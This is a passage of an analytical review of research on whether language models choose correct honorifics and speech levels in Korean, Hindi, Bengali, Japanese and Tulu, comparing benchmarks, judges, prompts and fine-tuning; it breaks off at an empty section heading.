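The human labels have weaknesses too. The three annotators, some of whom were co-authors, agreed almost perfectly on hae but disagreed on 14 of the 54 hapsyo replies. Jeong and colleagues added the ending check after seeing the judges fail during this calibration, so 0.94 may be slightly too high. But a list of verb endings leaves little room for tuning, and the gain on hapsyo is far too large to be an accident.

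Checking by rule takes little compute, and the approach would probably work in other languages, though each would need its own list. For Javanese, the natural equivalent would be the dictionary program that beat GPT-4o at recognising speech levels.

The judges in LoCar are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may read verb endings better. The closest recent test is *JuICE* (2026), for which researchers at KAIST, Google and Universitas Gadjah Mada recruited 44 native speakers to mark cultural and linguistic errors in 1,050 chatbot answers, 150 of them in Korean. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best judge overall, found 55 per cent of the confirmed errors, and 46 per cent of the passages it marked contained one. Claude Opus 4.7 marked fewer passages and found 36 per cent. Strong recent models therefore still miss much of what a native reader notices. However, these figures cover all the languages and many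 kinds of error, including mistakes in tone and register, so they don't show how often a 2026 judge would confuse haeyo with hapsyo.

*JuICE* also tried to improve a judge, Gemma 4 31B, by changing its prompt. Adding definitions of the error types raised the share of errors it found from 34 to 37 per cent. Adding examples instead raised it to 38, and adding both raised it to 39. In each case the judge also raised more false alarms, so overall accuracy barely changed.

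Other languages have this problem too. In *A Universal Vibe?* (2026), GPT-4o mini's formality ratings had a correlation of 0.77 with human ratings in English, 0.47 in Hebrew and 0.37 in Russian. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 30 texts per language. Even so, LLM judges are now common in this kind of research. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews 33 papers that use them in multilingual settings.

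### What LoCar leaves open

Jeong and colleagues drew 50 test questions for each of their conversation measures. With 50 replies, a score near 50 per cent has a standard error of about seven points. The speech-level scores are probably based on more than 50 replies, since a score of 7 per cent would not be a whole number of replies out of 50. Each model answered twelve sets of 50, and if the researchers pooled them, each level had about 200 replies and a standard error of three to four points. In that case, the gap between Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 on haeyo could still be chance, but the gap between either of them and Kanana could not.

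The data are private and belong partly to an industry partner, so outsiders can't run newer models on the same questions. The study describes the scoring in detail, though, so they could rebuild the test with their own questions. LoCar also uses only text, whereas a real car assistant has to understand speech over road noise and read its answers aloud.

The biggest gap in the evidence on prompting is the wording of the instruction, which Jeong and colleagues describe only as telling the model to use the assigned style. If it was a single line naming the level, the low scores are evidence about bare instructions, and a prompt that listed the endings might have done better. Unlike the Javanese study, LoCar has no condition with rules added or removed. It also doesn't compare instructions with exemplars or fine-tuning.

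The study may, however, allow a comparison between prompting with and without example answers. Seven of the twelve sets are conversations with several turns, in which the model is given the earlier questions and their reference answers. The researchers prepared reference answers in all three speech levels. If the earlier answers were in the assigned level, the model had examples to imitate, but if they were in another level, the examples contradicted the instruction. The study reports only one combined score per level; separate scores for single questions and longer conversations would give a first idea of how much such examples help.

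### Switching levels on request

*KITE* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) varied the number of examples and tested models from 2024 or earlier. It has 100 instructions specific to Korean, 25 of which ask the model to switch between polite and casual speech. One asks for a casual version of "I had a really good time yesterday. Let's meet again." The other 75 involve acrostic poems, sentences without certain grammatical particles, and the two Korean number systems. A rule-based program checks the answers.

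| Model | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.4% | 66.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 51.8% | 45.7% |
| Gemma 7B | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| EEVE 10.8B | 48.7% | 44.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 46.2% | 52.3% |
| HyperCLOVA X 003 | 45.7% | 48.2% |
| Solar 1 Mini Chat | 33.0% | 34.0% |

Kim and colleagues also translated a separate set of general instructions from English, mostly about format and length, and GPT-4o scored 89.4 per cent on these without examples. So it could follow instructions written in Korean but had more trouble when they concerned the language itself. The published scores combine all four types of task, so it is unclear how much of that trouble came from honorifics.

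In Kim and colleagues' table, four models improved on the Korean tasks with five examples and three declined, although the researchers write that examples made performance worse, contrary to what they expected. The changes are small. The percentages imply 197 checks, so GPT-4o's gain amounts to nine more passes. The researchers also drew the examples at random from the whole dataset, so a request for casual speech could follow five examples about poems and numbers. We can therefore infer little about what a hotel or a carmaker would gain from showing a model five good replies in the right speech level. KITE also treats politeness as binary, whereas the difficulty in LoCar was mostly between two polite levels.

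### Choosing an ending that fits the sentence

Korean endings also carry meanings other than politeness. *-ne* can express mild surprise, *-ma* a promise and *-guna* a sudden realisation. *Making Sense of Korean Sentences* (Yu, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models understand such differences. Its dataset, KoSEnd, has 3,000 sentences from language learners, newspapers and academic summaries, each rewritten with 15 types of ending. Eleven small models, with up to 10.7 billion parameters, had to pick the most natural use from four options. They averaged between 11 and 15 per cent, or between 16 and 21 per cent when the options included "none of these".

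These very low scores are hard to interpret. Random guessing among four options with one right answer would score 25 per cent, so either some questions have several right answers or the models did worse than chance. The order of the options also mattered a great deal, and Gemma 2 9B's accuracy changed by 20 points when the researchers rotated them. People labelled only 60 of the sentences, and GPT-4 Turbo labelled the rest. In a smaller trial with the "none" option, Llama 3.1 70B scored 35 per cent on declarative endings and Qwen2.5 72B scored 36. But Llama 3.1 8B scored 28 per cent in that trial and 15 in the main test, so the two sets of results aren't comparable.

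Yu and colleagues suggest that models understand endings better when the prompt warns them that none of the endings might fit. But their comparison changed the questions as well as the prompt, because the second version added sentences for which "none" was the right answer. Nearly all the endings in KoSEnd are plain or casual, so it isn't evidence about the confusion between haeyo and hapsyo. At most, it suggests that small models from 2024 understood Korean endings poorly in general.

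### Training on the instruction

Some Korean developers train their models on requests of this kind. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) describes training data in which each question comes with constraints on tone, format or length. One sample request asks for a table of under 100 characters in "honorific Korean", and the developers discarded answers that broke the constraints. A prompt that works on such a model works partly because of this training, so the result can't be credited to prompting alone. The training may not help with LoCar's main difficulty, though, because haeyo and hapsyo both count as honorific Korean, and a model could satisfy that request every time without learning to tell them apart.

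Older translation systems had a more direct version of this training. *SYSTRAN's Pure Neural Machine Translation Systems* (2016) describes an English-to-Korean translator that learned formal and informal settings from labelled examples. In a small test, it produced the right level for 30 of 44 formal sentences (68 per cent) and 35 of 44 informal ones (80 per cent). Its technology was far weaker than that of any model in LoCar, but it had only two settings to tell apart.

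## Hindi and Bengali: which honorific a model picks when the prompt leaves it open

LoCar's prompts specified which speech level to use, but most prompts don't. Someone who asks a chatbot in Hindi for a short biography of a scientist rarely says how respectful the verbs should be, yet nearly every sentence about the scientist will show some degree of respect. *Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings* (Mukherjee, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) compared the forms models choose in this situation with those used in Hindi and Bengali Wikipedia.

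The forms mark respect for the person spoken about, as *-si-* does in Korean.

| Language and subject | "writes", not honoured | "writes", honoured |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi, about a man | *vah likhtā hai* | *ve likhte haiṅ* |
| Hindi, about a woman | *vah likhtī hai* | *ve likhtī haiṅ* |
| Bengali, about either | *se lekhe* | *tini lekhen* |

Bengali third-person pronouns mark respect but not gender, so a writer who uses *tini* for men and *se* for women makes a social distinction that the grammar doesn't require. Hindi marks both. Its honorific *ve* is also the ordinary word for "they", so a reader sometimes needs context to tell one respected writer from several writers.

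### The pattern in Wikipedia

Mukherjee and colleagues had GPT-4o, a model from 2024, annotate the honorific pronouns and verb forms in 10,000 articles in each language. They then examined how honorific use varied with the subject's gender, age group, fame and cultural origin.

Honorifics were more common in Bengali than in Hindi. In both languages, plain forms were more common than honorifics for children, infamous people and people from foreign cultures, whom the study calls "exotic". Men received honorifics more often than women in both languages, and the gap was larger in Hindi.

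Wikipedia's general editing policies apply to every language edition and contain no rules for particular languages, so the patterns probably reflect the habits of many editors more than any decision about who deserves respect. The gender gap may also partly reflect differences in age or profession, for example if more of the women with articles are young performers and more of the men are elderly politicians. Isolating the effect of gender would require comparing men and women of similar age and profession.

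The annotation is also uncertain. GPT-4o recognised none of the Ngoko Alus sentences in the Javanese test, so its labels need checking. Hindi and Bengali should be easier, because the third person has only two levels and common words mark them. Still, an annotator could mistake a plural *ve* in Hindi for an honorific one. Bengali *tini* doesn't have this problem because it is always singular. Labels such as "infamous" and "exotic" also require more judgement than gender or age. The large patterns could remain despite a fair number of random errors, but errors more common for one group than another could create or hide a gap.

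### How the task changes the choice

Mukherjee and colleagues then tested six models on 1,000 subjects balanced by cultural origin. In some tasks the models wrote text about these subjects, and in others they translated text. Their choice of honorifics differed from Wikipedia's and varied with the task, the language and the kind of person described, so the models can't be described simply as more or less respectful than Wikipedia.

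The task could matter partly because a translation fixes the content and often the genre. A source sentence that reads like the opening of an encyclopedia article strongly suggests an encyclopedic style. In free writing, the model must choose the genre itself unless the prompt names one.

The choice of honorific could also depend on how much information the prompt gives about the person. A model can infer details such as age, fame and nationality from a name, but few of them from a description like "a woman from a village".

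A name could also bring a model's choices closer to Wikipedia's through memorisation, since language models commonly train on Wikipedia and may partly remember how the Hindi article refers to a famous person. In that case, a match with Wikipedia reflects exposure to the article and is weak evidence of how the model would refer to someone without one. Most people whom users write about, such as a neighbour or a new manager, have no article.

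The differences between tasks that Mukherjee and colleagues found are hard to explain by a rule that depends only on the person, such as "use the honorific for any adult of standing". But human writers also change forms with the genre. A novelist may introduce an unnamed woman with *vah* where a journalist would use *ve*, and convention leaves the writer of an official Bengali letter less choice. Some of the variation between tasks may therefore be appropriate to the kind of text. Testing this would require comparing the models' free writing with stories, news reports and letters by Hindi and Bengali authors, because Wikipedia is only one genre and a fairly formal one.

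On content, *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) similarly reports that models reproduce a country's gender patterns when asked about them but lean towards men when they generate media in local languages. In both cases, asking a model about a norm would be a poor substitute for looking at what it writes.

### Choosing a word for "you"

The Wikipedia comparison covers only the third person. A newer test for Bengali, *BanglaSocialBench* (Sijan, Rifat and colleagues, 2026), covers the second-person pronouns *āpni*, *tumi* and *tui*. It asked twelve models from 2024 and 2025 which pronoun the speaker would conventionally use in each of 590 short scenarios written in Bengali. In one, a mother angrily asks her teenage son about his studies, and in another, a teenage boy tells an elderly cobbler to clean his shoes. The prompts described the people and the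 setting but contained no rules or examples.

Two native speakers labelled each scenario and could mark a second pronoun as acceptable. In the final set, 157 scenarios have two acceptable answers, so random guessing would score 42 per cent. Sijan and colleagues' published test statistics imply that Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose an acceptable pronoun in about 85 per cent of scenarios, GPT-4o in about 83 per cent, and DeepSeek-V3.1 in about 69 per cent.

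Most models were significantly more likely to be too polite than too familiar, and DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemma 3 12B often used *āpni* where a Bangladeshi speaker would use *tumi* or *tui*. Mistakes were concentrated in informal settings and in scenarios where an older person addresses a younger one. It would sound strange, though not rude, for an aunt to call her small niece *āpni*.

In all twelve models, the error rate was significantly related to the speakers' relative age but not to their genders. This is mildly reassuring after the results from Wikipedia, but each combination of genders had only roughly 150 scenarios, so the test could easily have missed a gap of a few points. The test also compared error rates, which don't show whether the models used honorifics equally often for men and women.

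Sijan and colleagues also measured the probability that six of the models assigned to each pronoun. On the scenarios with two acceptable answers, five of the six, including GPT-4o, typically put almost all the probability on one. This isn't an error in itself, since any speaker has to settle on one pronoun, but it shows that a model can be nearly certain of its choice where native speakers would accept another. Taken with the results of Mukherjee and colleagues, it also suggests that a model's confidence on a single prompt is weak evidence that it would make the same choice in a different task.

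Newer work on Hindi doesn't fill this gap. *VakyArth* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five models, including Gemma 4 31B, understood implied meanings in Hindi and three other Indian languages. Models took *dekhte hain, try karungi* ("let's see, I'll try") as a real plan to attend, when Hindi speakers would hear a polite refusal. A model could learn to recognise that refusal and still choose the wrong pronoun in its reply.

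### Should a model copy usage?

Mukherjee and colleagues treat departures from Wikipedia's use of honorifics as a sign that models haven't absorbed the social norms of Hindi and Bengali. That standard works well enough for children but is much harder to defend for women, because a model that matched Wikipedia perfectly would use honorifics for women less often than for men.

There is a reasonable case for copying usage anyway, since honorifics get their meaning from how speakers use them. A model that wrote *tini* about a toddler would sound comic, and one that used it for a notorious murderer might seem to be defending him. Someone who asks for a Hindi translation usually wants what a competent Hindi writer would produce. A developer who corrects the pattern also replaces Hindi speakers' habits with the company's own preference, and the company may employ few people who speak the language.

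The argument against copying Wikipedia's pattern is that a pattern in a large body of text may not be a norm that anyone holds. An editor can write *vah* about an actress and *ve* about a politician without believing that women deserve less respect, and few editors would defend that rule if they saw it written down. A model that copied the pattern would repeat it in many replies, some of which would end up in the training data of later models. On this view, a model improves on Wikipedia if it uses honorific forms for women as often as for men of similar age and fame.

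The right choice seems to depend on the attribute. Speakers can readily state and defend the convention about children, so a model should follow it. Plain forms for infamous people express a judgement, which may suit a novel but not a neutral encyclopedia. Plain forms for foreigners could signal distance more than disrespect, but native speakers would have to judge that. The gender gap is the hardest to defend. It is also the easiest to drop, because *ve likhtī haiṅ* is ordinary Hindi and would not seem odd in a biography of a woman scientist.

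One model might differ from Wikipedia by using honorifics for women more often, and another by using them for nobody. A single measure of distance could give both the same score, although the first change removes an inequality and the second makes the model ruder to everyone. A useful score would show the direction of the difference for each attribute separately.

Evidence about which forms speakers endorse is missing. Sijan and colleagues asked their annotators for widely shared expectations rather than personal preferences, so the labels record what people believe the convention is, which can differ from what they write and from what they think is right. Researchers could show Hindi speakers two biographies that differ only in the subject's gender, ask them to fill in the verbs, and then ask whether any difference in their answers was justified.

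### Asking for one norm or the other

In principle, a prompt could settle the choice of honorific by asking for either typical usage or equal treatment, but only if models respond differently to the two requests. Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) tested this in November, in *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, with 697 pairs of people who had identical qualifications but differed in characteristics such as race, gender or class. They asked the models who was likely to get a job, a flat or some other outcome, and then who should get it.

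The main score is how often a model treats the two people equally when deciding, minus how often it does so when predicting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.55 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.52, so they often predicted unequal treatment without recommending it. GPT-5.5 scored −0.14, or 0.02 without the instruction to pick one person, so it hardly distinguished the two questions. Removing one word from a simplified version of the prompt could shift a model's average by as much as 0.46. The scenarios don't involve honorifics, but the results suggest that some 2026 models could distinguish "write as Hindi Wikipedia does" from "treat men and women alike", and that others might not.

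Training may pull models towards the norms that people endorse. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) tested how well 120 models predicted what people had done in games such as bargaining over money. It compared models from before and after alignment, the training that fits a model's answers to human preferences. The versions from before alignment predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons, but the aligned versions did better on one-off games and simple lotteries, where people stay closer to what theory recommends. When the models were told to predict what a human would do, the aligned versions still lost by 105 comparisons to 3.

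If the same holds for honorifics, a prompt that asks for ordinary usage may still produce a more polite or more even-handed version of it. That would fit the excess of *āpni* in Bengali. But Sijan and colleagues suggest instead that the excess arises because most of the Bengali text available for training is formal. Running their scenarios on a model before and after alignment would help separate the two explanations.

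An explicit instruction can also fail for reasons of grammar. In *Cultural Fidelity in English-to-Hindi Translation*, Savi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied sentences whose gender is lost in Hindi. "She completed the project" can become *usne projekṭ pūrā kiyā*, where the verb agrees with "project" and nothing shows that a woman completed it. Honorific forms can hide gender too. The Indian translation model Sarvam kept gender recognisable in 16.0 per cent of 15,750 English sentences that stated it, and in 14.6 per cent when explicitly instructed to preserve it.

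Savi and colleagues did better by having GPT-4o mini write five candidate translations, using prompts suited to the type of sentence, and choosing the one that best preserved the gender. They also let it add a word such as "woman" where the grammar would otherwise hide the gender. This raised the figure for Sarvam's translations to 49.7 per cent. In a smaller test of the method, however, human ratings of fluency fell from 4.36 to 3.37 out of 5, because the added words often sounded awkward. An instruction to use *ve* for every adult should be easier to follow, because Hindi already has this form and no extra words are needed.

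## Japanese: when one line about the reader is enough

Telling the Hindi translation model Sarvam to preserve gender did not help, but instructions did more for translation from English into Japanese. In *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025) had GPT-4.5, a model from February 2025, translate five workplace emails with three different prompts, and asked 50 native speakers of Japanese to rate the translations. Ratings were higher when the prompt specified who was writing to whom, and adding a paragraph of rules on Japanese business etiquette raised them only a little more. This study is the strongest evidence that instructions alone can work in a language with a demanding honorific system, although the task was easier than most.

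### Five emails and three prompts

Native speakers of American English at a large technology company wrote the emails. The content was fictional, but they wrote as they naturally would to a supervisor. In one email, the writer asks for two more days to finish a report. In the others, the writers decline an event outside working hours, object to an unrealistic timeline, apologise for sending incorrect data, and thank the supervisor for approving a proposal.

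| Prompt | Contents |
|---|---|
| Plain | A one-sentence request to translate the email into Japanese |
| Audience-targeted | Gives the model the role of an experienced translator who knows Japanese business etiquette. States that a US-based subordinate is writing to a Japanese supervisor. Asks for natural, polite and culturally sensitive language |
| Instructional | Adds rules to the audience-targeted prompt: address the supervisor by surname and job title, open and close with set phrases, use honorifics throughout, sign with a full name, avoid direct refusals, and apologise more often |

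The instructional prompt includes a few set phrases, such as the opening *osewa ni natte orimasu*, but none of the three prompts contains a finished email to imitate, so all are zero-shot. The model translated each email once per prompt, which gave 15 Japanese texts.

### How the translations changed

Tenzer trained a native Japanese speaker to mark up the texts with a coding scheme from cross-cultural linguistics. The table gives totals for the five emails. "Softeners" make a statement less forceful, and "intensifiers" make it more forceful, usually by strengthening an apology or thanks in these emails.

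| Feature | English originals | Plain | Audience-targeted | Instructional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First names | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Surnames | 0 | 0 | 12 | 11 |
| Job titles | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Softeners | 12 | 9 | 5 | 13 |
| Intensifiers | 7 | 7 | 15 | 13 |
| Apologies that introduce a request or objection | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

With the plain prompt, the model kept the American first names and attached *-san* or *-sama*, which a Japanese manager could find overfamiliar. With the audience-targeted prompt, it used surnames for both people, though the prompt had no rule about names. With the instructional prompt, it added job titles and full-name signatures, as the prompt's rules required. With all three prompts, the model dropped nearly all the pronouns, as is normal in Japanese.

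Tenzer and colleagues report that intensifiers increased steadily with each prompt, but their counts show no increase between the second and third. Apart from names and titles, the rules mainly affected softeners, which rose from 5 to 13.

One of these softeners adds an admission that the sender never made. In the English email, the sender asks for more time and explains that a colleague's dashboard is out of date. The translation with the instructional prompt adds *watashi no kakunin busoku*, "my failure to check properly". A Japanese employee might well write this out of courtesy, but an American sender who can't read Japanese wouldn't know it was there. The raters didn't see the English originals, so they couldn't object to the addition either.

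### What Japanese readers thought

Each of the 50 raters read all 15 translations in random order. They rated from 1 to 7 how well the politeness, directness and formality suited the situation, and how willing they would be to go along with the email.

| Prompt | Appropriateness | Willingness to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5.52 | 5.41 |
| Audience-targeted | 5.72 | 5.55 |
| Instructional | 5.83 | 5.64 |

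The researchers compared the prompts using a mixed-effects model, which estimates a separate baseline for each rater and each email. This accounts for people who rate everything highly and emails that are easier to like. On appropriateness, the audience-targeted prompt scored 0.20 points higher than the plain one (p = 0.037), and the instructional prompt scored 0.31 points higher (p < 0.001). The 0.11-point difference between the two longer prompts was not significant (p = 0.517). On willingness to comply, only the instructional prompt scored significantly higher than the plain one, by 0.23 points (p = 0.005).

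About two thirds of the gain in appropriateness came from the role, the addressee and the request for a polite tone. *Prompting for Pragmatics* (2026), the journal version of the study, calls this a threshold effect, because the rules changed the text further without significantly raising the ratings. The evidence for a threshold is thin, though. The rules' gain of 0.11 has a standard error of 0.07, so they may have added nothing or as much as a quarter of a point. Given the published standard errors, the difference between this gain and the first step's 0.20 could easily be chance, and a steady rise would fit the data about as well.

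The gains are also small, because the plain translations already scored 5.52 out of 7. According to *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a translation benchmark, systems translating from English into Japanese often write too casually or misuse honorifics unless something controls the formality, but most raters did not much mind whatever GPT-4.5 got wrong with the plain prompt. They may have missed finer differences, because the median rater finished in 14 minutes, less than a minute for each email and its eight questions.

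The direction of the result is more reliable than its size. Each prompt was tested on only five emails, with one translation of each, so a single unusually good or bad translation could noticeably shift an average. The mixed-effects model accounts for some emails being more likeable overall, but not for a better prompt helping some emails more than others.

### Which part of the prompt helped

Tenzer and colleagues advise users to add one line of cultural context, but they did not test a one-line prompt. Their audience-targeted prompt has several sentences and combines a role, a relationship and a request for politeness. Any one of these might account for most of the gain. Adding them one at a time would show which one does, and the prompt "translate this politely" would be a useful comparison.

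All five emails are from a subordinate to a supervisor, so a model that wrote its most deferential Japanese every time would do well on this test. The Javanese and Korean tests required several levels of deference, and models had much more trouble with them.

The language of the prompt may also matter. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash draft emails to a supervisor, then counted markers of indirectness and deference, such as hedges, apologies and polite request forms. All three models used substantially more of these markers when prompted in Japanese than in English. Tenzer and colleagues wrote all their prompts in English, so a plain request in Japanese might have narrowed the gap without any mention of the reader.

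Sakai and colleagues also found that people tend to keep a draft's tone. They asked 86 Japanese employees to write one email unaided, one with a blunt AI draft and one with a deferential AI draft. With the blunt draft, about 87 per cent of the words in their final emails came from the draft, and the emails had 3.7 fewer of these markers per 100 words than the unaided ones. With the deferential draft, the average changed by only 0.23. The researchers chose the drafts to contrast strongly, so everyday drafts would probably have less effect. But if native speakers send most of a blunt draft to their boss unchanged, the model's default tone matters even for users who could correct it.

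### What made the task easy

When a model translates an email from English, the original supplies the request, the reasons and the order of the points, which leaves the model to adjust the tone. The reader is the same throughout, so one decision about politeness holds from the greeting to the signature. A short email also gives the model few chances to slip out of that register.

Dialogue lacks most of these advantages. In March 2026, Fong and Hayashi tested similar instructions in *Prompt-Based Interventions and Evaluation Challenges in Culturally Aware Dialogue Translation*, using Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, to translate conversations. They added lines stating that the conversation was casual or business and that the translation should suit a Japanese or North American audience. They scored the results with COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality.

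For casual conversations translated into Japanese, the COMET score rose from 0.727 with the basic prompt to 0.791 with a line asking for coherence between turns, and to 0.805 when a line about the audience was also added. For business conversations, it fell from 0.773 to 0.736 with all the additions, and the share of usable translations fell from 92 to 72 per cent. Fong and Hayashi show with examples that COMET can undervalue a translation that departs from the literal wording for good reasons. However, when they checked translations by hand, unnatural style made up 46 per cent of the errors in Japanese, and the mix of errors hardly changed between prompts.

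The weaker model may explain much of the difference from the email study, but the prompts also included less information about the people. "This is a business conversation" doesn't specify which speaker outranks the other, and the right level of respect in a dialogue can change with every turn.

In the Javanese conversation test, too, rules added little to a prompt that already stated the speakers' roles. But GPT-4.5 could write suitable Japanese when given the roles, whereas the 2024 models mostly could not write suitable Javanese even with them. This suggests that a short description of the reader works by getting a model to use forms it already handles well.

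Models have plenty of opportunity to learn those forms, because Japanese is a high-resource language and its business emails follow set conventions that appear in many templates and etiquette guides. Tenzer and colleagues caution that a brief prompt is likely to succeed only for languages and cultures that are well represented in the training data. For others, they expect users to need longer instructions or a model with richer cultural training.

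They did not test this, but newer evidence supports the first part. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) gave models instructions about the audience and purpose of a translation in more than 50 languages. The instructions made the translations fit their purpose better, and the gains were greater for larger models and higher-resource languages. The Javanese result makes the second part less certain, though researchers have since tried more detailed prompts for Tulu.

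*Beyond "To whom it may concern"* also found that a capable model can write the instruction from the surrounding document and keep most of the benefit. An email thread often shows who reports to whom, so a translation tool might be able to supply that instruction without asking the user.

### Register in a very small model

Even a very small Japanese model seems to respond to a prompt's description of the people involved. Braun (2026), in *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models*, published the J-PragEval test in April and ran it on TinySwallow-1.5B, a Japanese–English model with 1.5 billion parameters. The test has 56 items for each of four skills. Each item pairs two scenarios with two continuations, and the score depends on which continuation the model assigns a higher probability. The "flip rate" is the share of items in which the more probable continuation changes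 with the scenario.

| Skill | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Choosing an honorific register | 93% |
| Choosing between verbs such as *ageru* and *kureru*, which both mean "give" but differ in whose side the speaker takes | 79% |
| Working out who a sentence without a subject is about | 77% |
| Refusing indirectly, for example with *chotto…* ("it's a bit…") | 43% |

A flip shows that the model is sensitive to the scenario, but the change could be in the wrong direction. A model that used honorifics with friends and casual forms with clients would also have a high flip rate.

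The accuracy figures don't settle this because they are inconsistent with the flip rates. For indirect refusals, the model reportedly preferred the correct continuation in 0 per cent of items under one scenario and 2 per cent under the other. A model that is always wrong would flip every time if the correct answer changes with the scenario and never if it stays the same, but the reported flip rate is 43 per cent. Braun mentions the same 0 per cent as a result without the length correction, so the table may mix corrected and uncorrected scores.

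Braun wrote the items and checked them against a style guide, and plans to have native speakers annotate them independently for a later version. When one person writes all the items, their writing habits can reveal the answers. This seems to have happened with the refusals, where the indirect versions were longer than the direct ones and the paired scenarios differed in more than politeness. Braun attributes the low flip rate to these flaws rather than to the model.

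The register items could have similar problems. A simple classifier used the model's internal activity to distinguish their two kinds of scenario with 96 per cent accuracy, but it also reached 95 per cent on the flawed refusal items, so high accuracy does not show that the items are sound. J-PragEval also does not compare prompts and has results for only one model. It provides some evidence that describing the speakers can affect a small model's register, but not that the model then chooses the correct one.

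### Imitating one person

*YNTP-100* (Ding and Ito, 2025) compared prompts, exemplars and fine-tuning in Japanese, but for personal style. In the study, 33 Japanese users chatted for five days with computer-controlled characters in a virtual shared house. The models had to predict each user's replies on the fifth day.

The zero-shot prompt described the house and gave the incoming message, with no information about the user. The few-shot prompt added the user's replies from the first four days and an instruction to note features such as formality, length and the choice of pronoun for "I". Fine-tuning used those replies as training data. The scores below measure how close the predicted replies were in meaning to the real ones (higher is closer).

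| Model | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.188 | 0.558 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.177 | 0.540 | – |
| ELYZA 8B (adapted for Japanese) | 0.160 | 0.471 | 0.571 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.189 | 0.470 | 0.503 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.178 | 0.450 | 0.562 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.144 | 0.174 | 0.522 |

The large gains from zero-shot to few-shot are unsurprising, since a model can't imitate a person without information about them. The gains also don't separate the effect of describing the person from the effect of giving examples, because the few-shot prompt did both. Fine-tuning beat the few-shot prompt for all four models in the table that had both scores. Llama 3.1 8B needed fine-tuning most, because it gained almost nothing from the few-shot prompt. But Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best fine-tuned models with the few-shot prompt alone.

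A personal style can also conflict with social norms. If a user writes casually to everyone, the best prediction is a casual reply, even to someone who would expect *desu* and *masu*. The score may differ little between casual and polite replies, because *iku* and *ikimasu* both mean "I'll go". Ding and Ito used only automatic measures, so no Japanese reader judged whether the replies suited the listener.

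## Tulu and Nepali: detailed prompts and a few examples where text is scarce

A short description of the reader helped GPT-4.5 because the model could already write good business Japanese, but models can barely write Tulu. Tulu is a Dravidian language from the coast of Karnataka, a state in southern India whose official language is the related Kannada. India's 2011 census counted 1,846,849 native speakers, according to IANS's *Proposal for national recognition, development mission for Tulu language* (2026), and other estimates exceed two million. There is little Tulu text online. Volunteers began work on a Tulu Wikipedia in 2008, but it went live only in 2016, as Paniyadi reports in *10 Years of Tulu Wikipedia* (2026).

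In *Making Large Language Models Speak Tulu*, Devadiga and Chopra (2026) tried to make up for the scarcity of Tulu text with a long prompt. They tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, all from 2024 or early 2025. No published study appears to have repeated the experiment on newer models.

### Kannada in place of Tulu

The models often used Kannada words when the prompt only told them to answer in Tulu. Between 75 and 82 per cent of the replies contained at least one word from a list of 50 common Kannada words, such as *naanu* for "I", which is *yān* in Tulu. Devadiga and Chopra call this vocabulary contamination. Grammatical accuracy was between 15 and 25 per cent.

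Those replies were in Roman letters. The problem was worse in Kannada script, which Tulu speakers often use. When Gemini was asked questions in Kannada script and told to answer in Tulu, native speakers classified 88 per cent of its answers as entirely Kannada. The study reports this as 176 of 200 answers, but its design implies only 50 such answers, so the true count may be 44 of 50.

Contamination can happen even when the right word is among a model's top candidates. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) examined points where another model, Qwen3-8B, was liable to slip into the wrong language. A wrong-language candidate ranked first 57 per cent of the time, but a right-language candidate was in the top three 99 per cent of the time. In such cases a prompt only has to move an available word up the ranking. A model trained on very little Tulu may have no suitable candidate, so the prompt has to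 supply the word.

Reading is different, because a model can partly understand Tulu by treating it as Kannada. In *Cross Lingual Transfer in Tulu Legal Comprehension*, Shetty, Setty and Vidra (2026) had three models sort 60 Tulu legal complaints into categories. Llama 3 got 47 per cent right in Kannada script and 17 per cent in Roman letters, while random guessing would get 12.5 per cent. Hex-1 and Sarvam, two models trained on Indian languages, also did better in Kannada script. Giving the models a short note on Tulu grammar and vocabulary did not significantly change their scores, though a test this small could easily miss a modest gain.

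### The five layers of the prompt

The full prompt has about 2,800 tokens, the word pieces that models process, which is a few pages of text.

| Layer | Contents | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Tells the model to act as a native Tulu speaker and use a set romanisation | 200 |
| Prohibitions | Lists 50 Kannada words to avoid, each with its Tulu equivalent, under the heading "CRITICAL" | 600 |
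| Grammar | Gives verb tables, case endings, pronouns and word order | 1,200 |
| Examples | Shows 10 to 15 questions with answers in Tulu | 600 |
| Checklist | Tells the model to check its words, verbs, word order and case endings before answering | 200 |

An appendix divides the same total differently, with 800 tokens for grammar and 1,200 for examples, so the exact balance is uncertain.

Three native speakers helped write the grammar layer. They supplied full tables for 15 common verbs, covering formality as well as person, number, gender and tense. "To go" alone has 48 forms. Devadiga and Chopra checked the rules against 200 sentences from native speakers and found that they accounted for 92 per cent of the verb forms and 87 per cent of the case endings.

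They also designed the romanisation to make Tulu look less like Kannada. It marks long vowels and the consonants pronounced with the tongue curled back. It uses about 1.4 tokens per word, compared with 3.2 in Kannada script. They credit it with part of the improvement, but the published comparison seems to pair the Kannada script with a bare instruction and the new romanisation with the full prompt, so the effect of the script alone is unclear.

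### What each layer added

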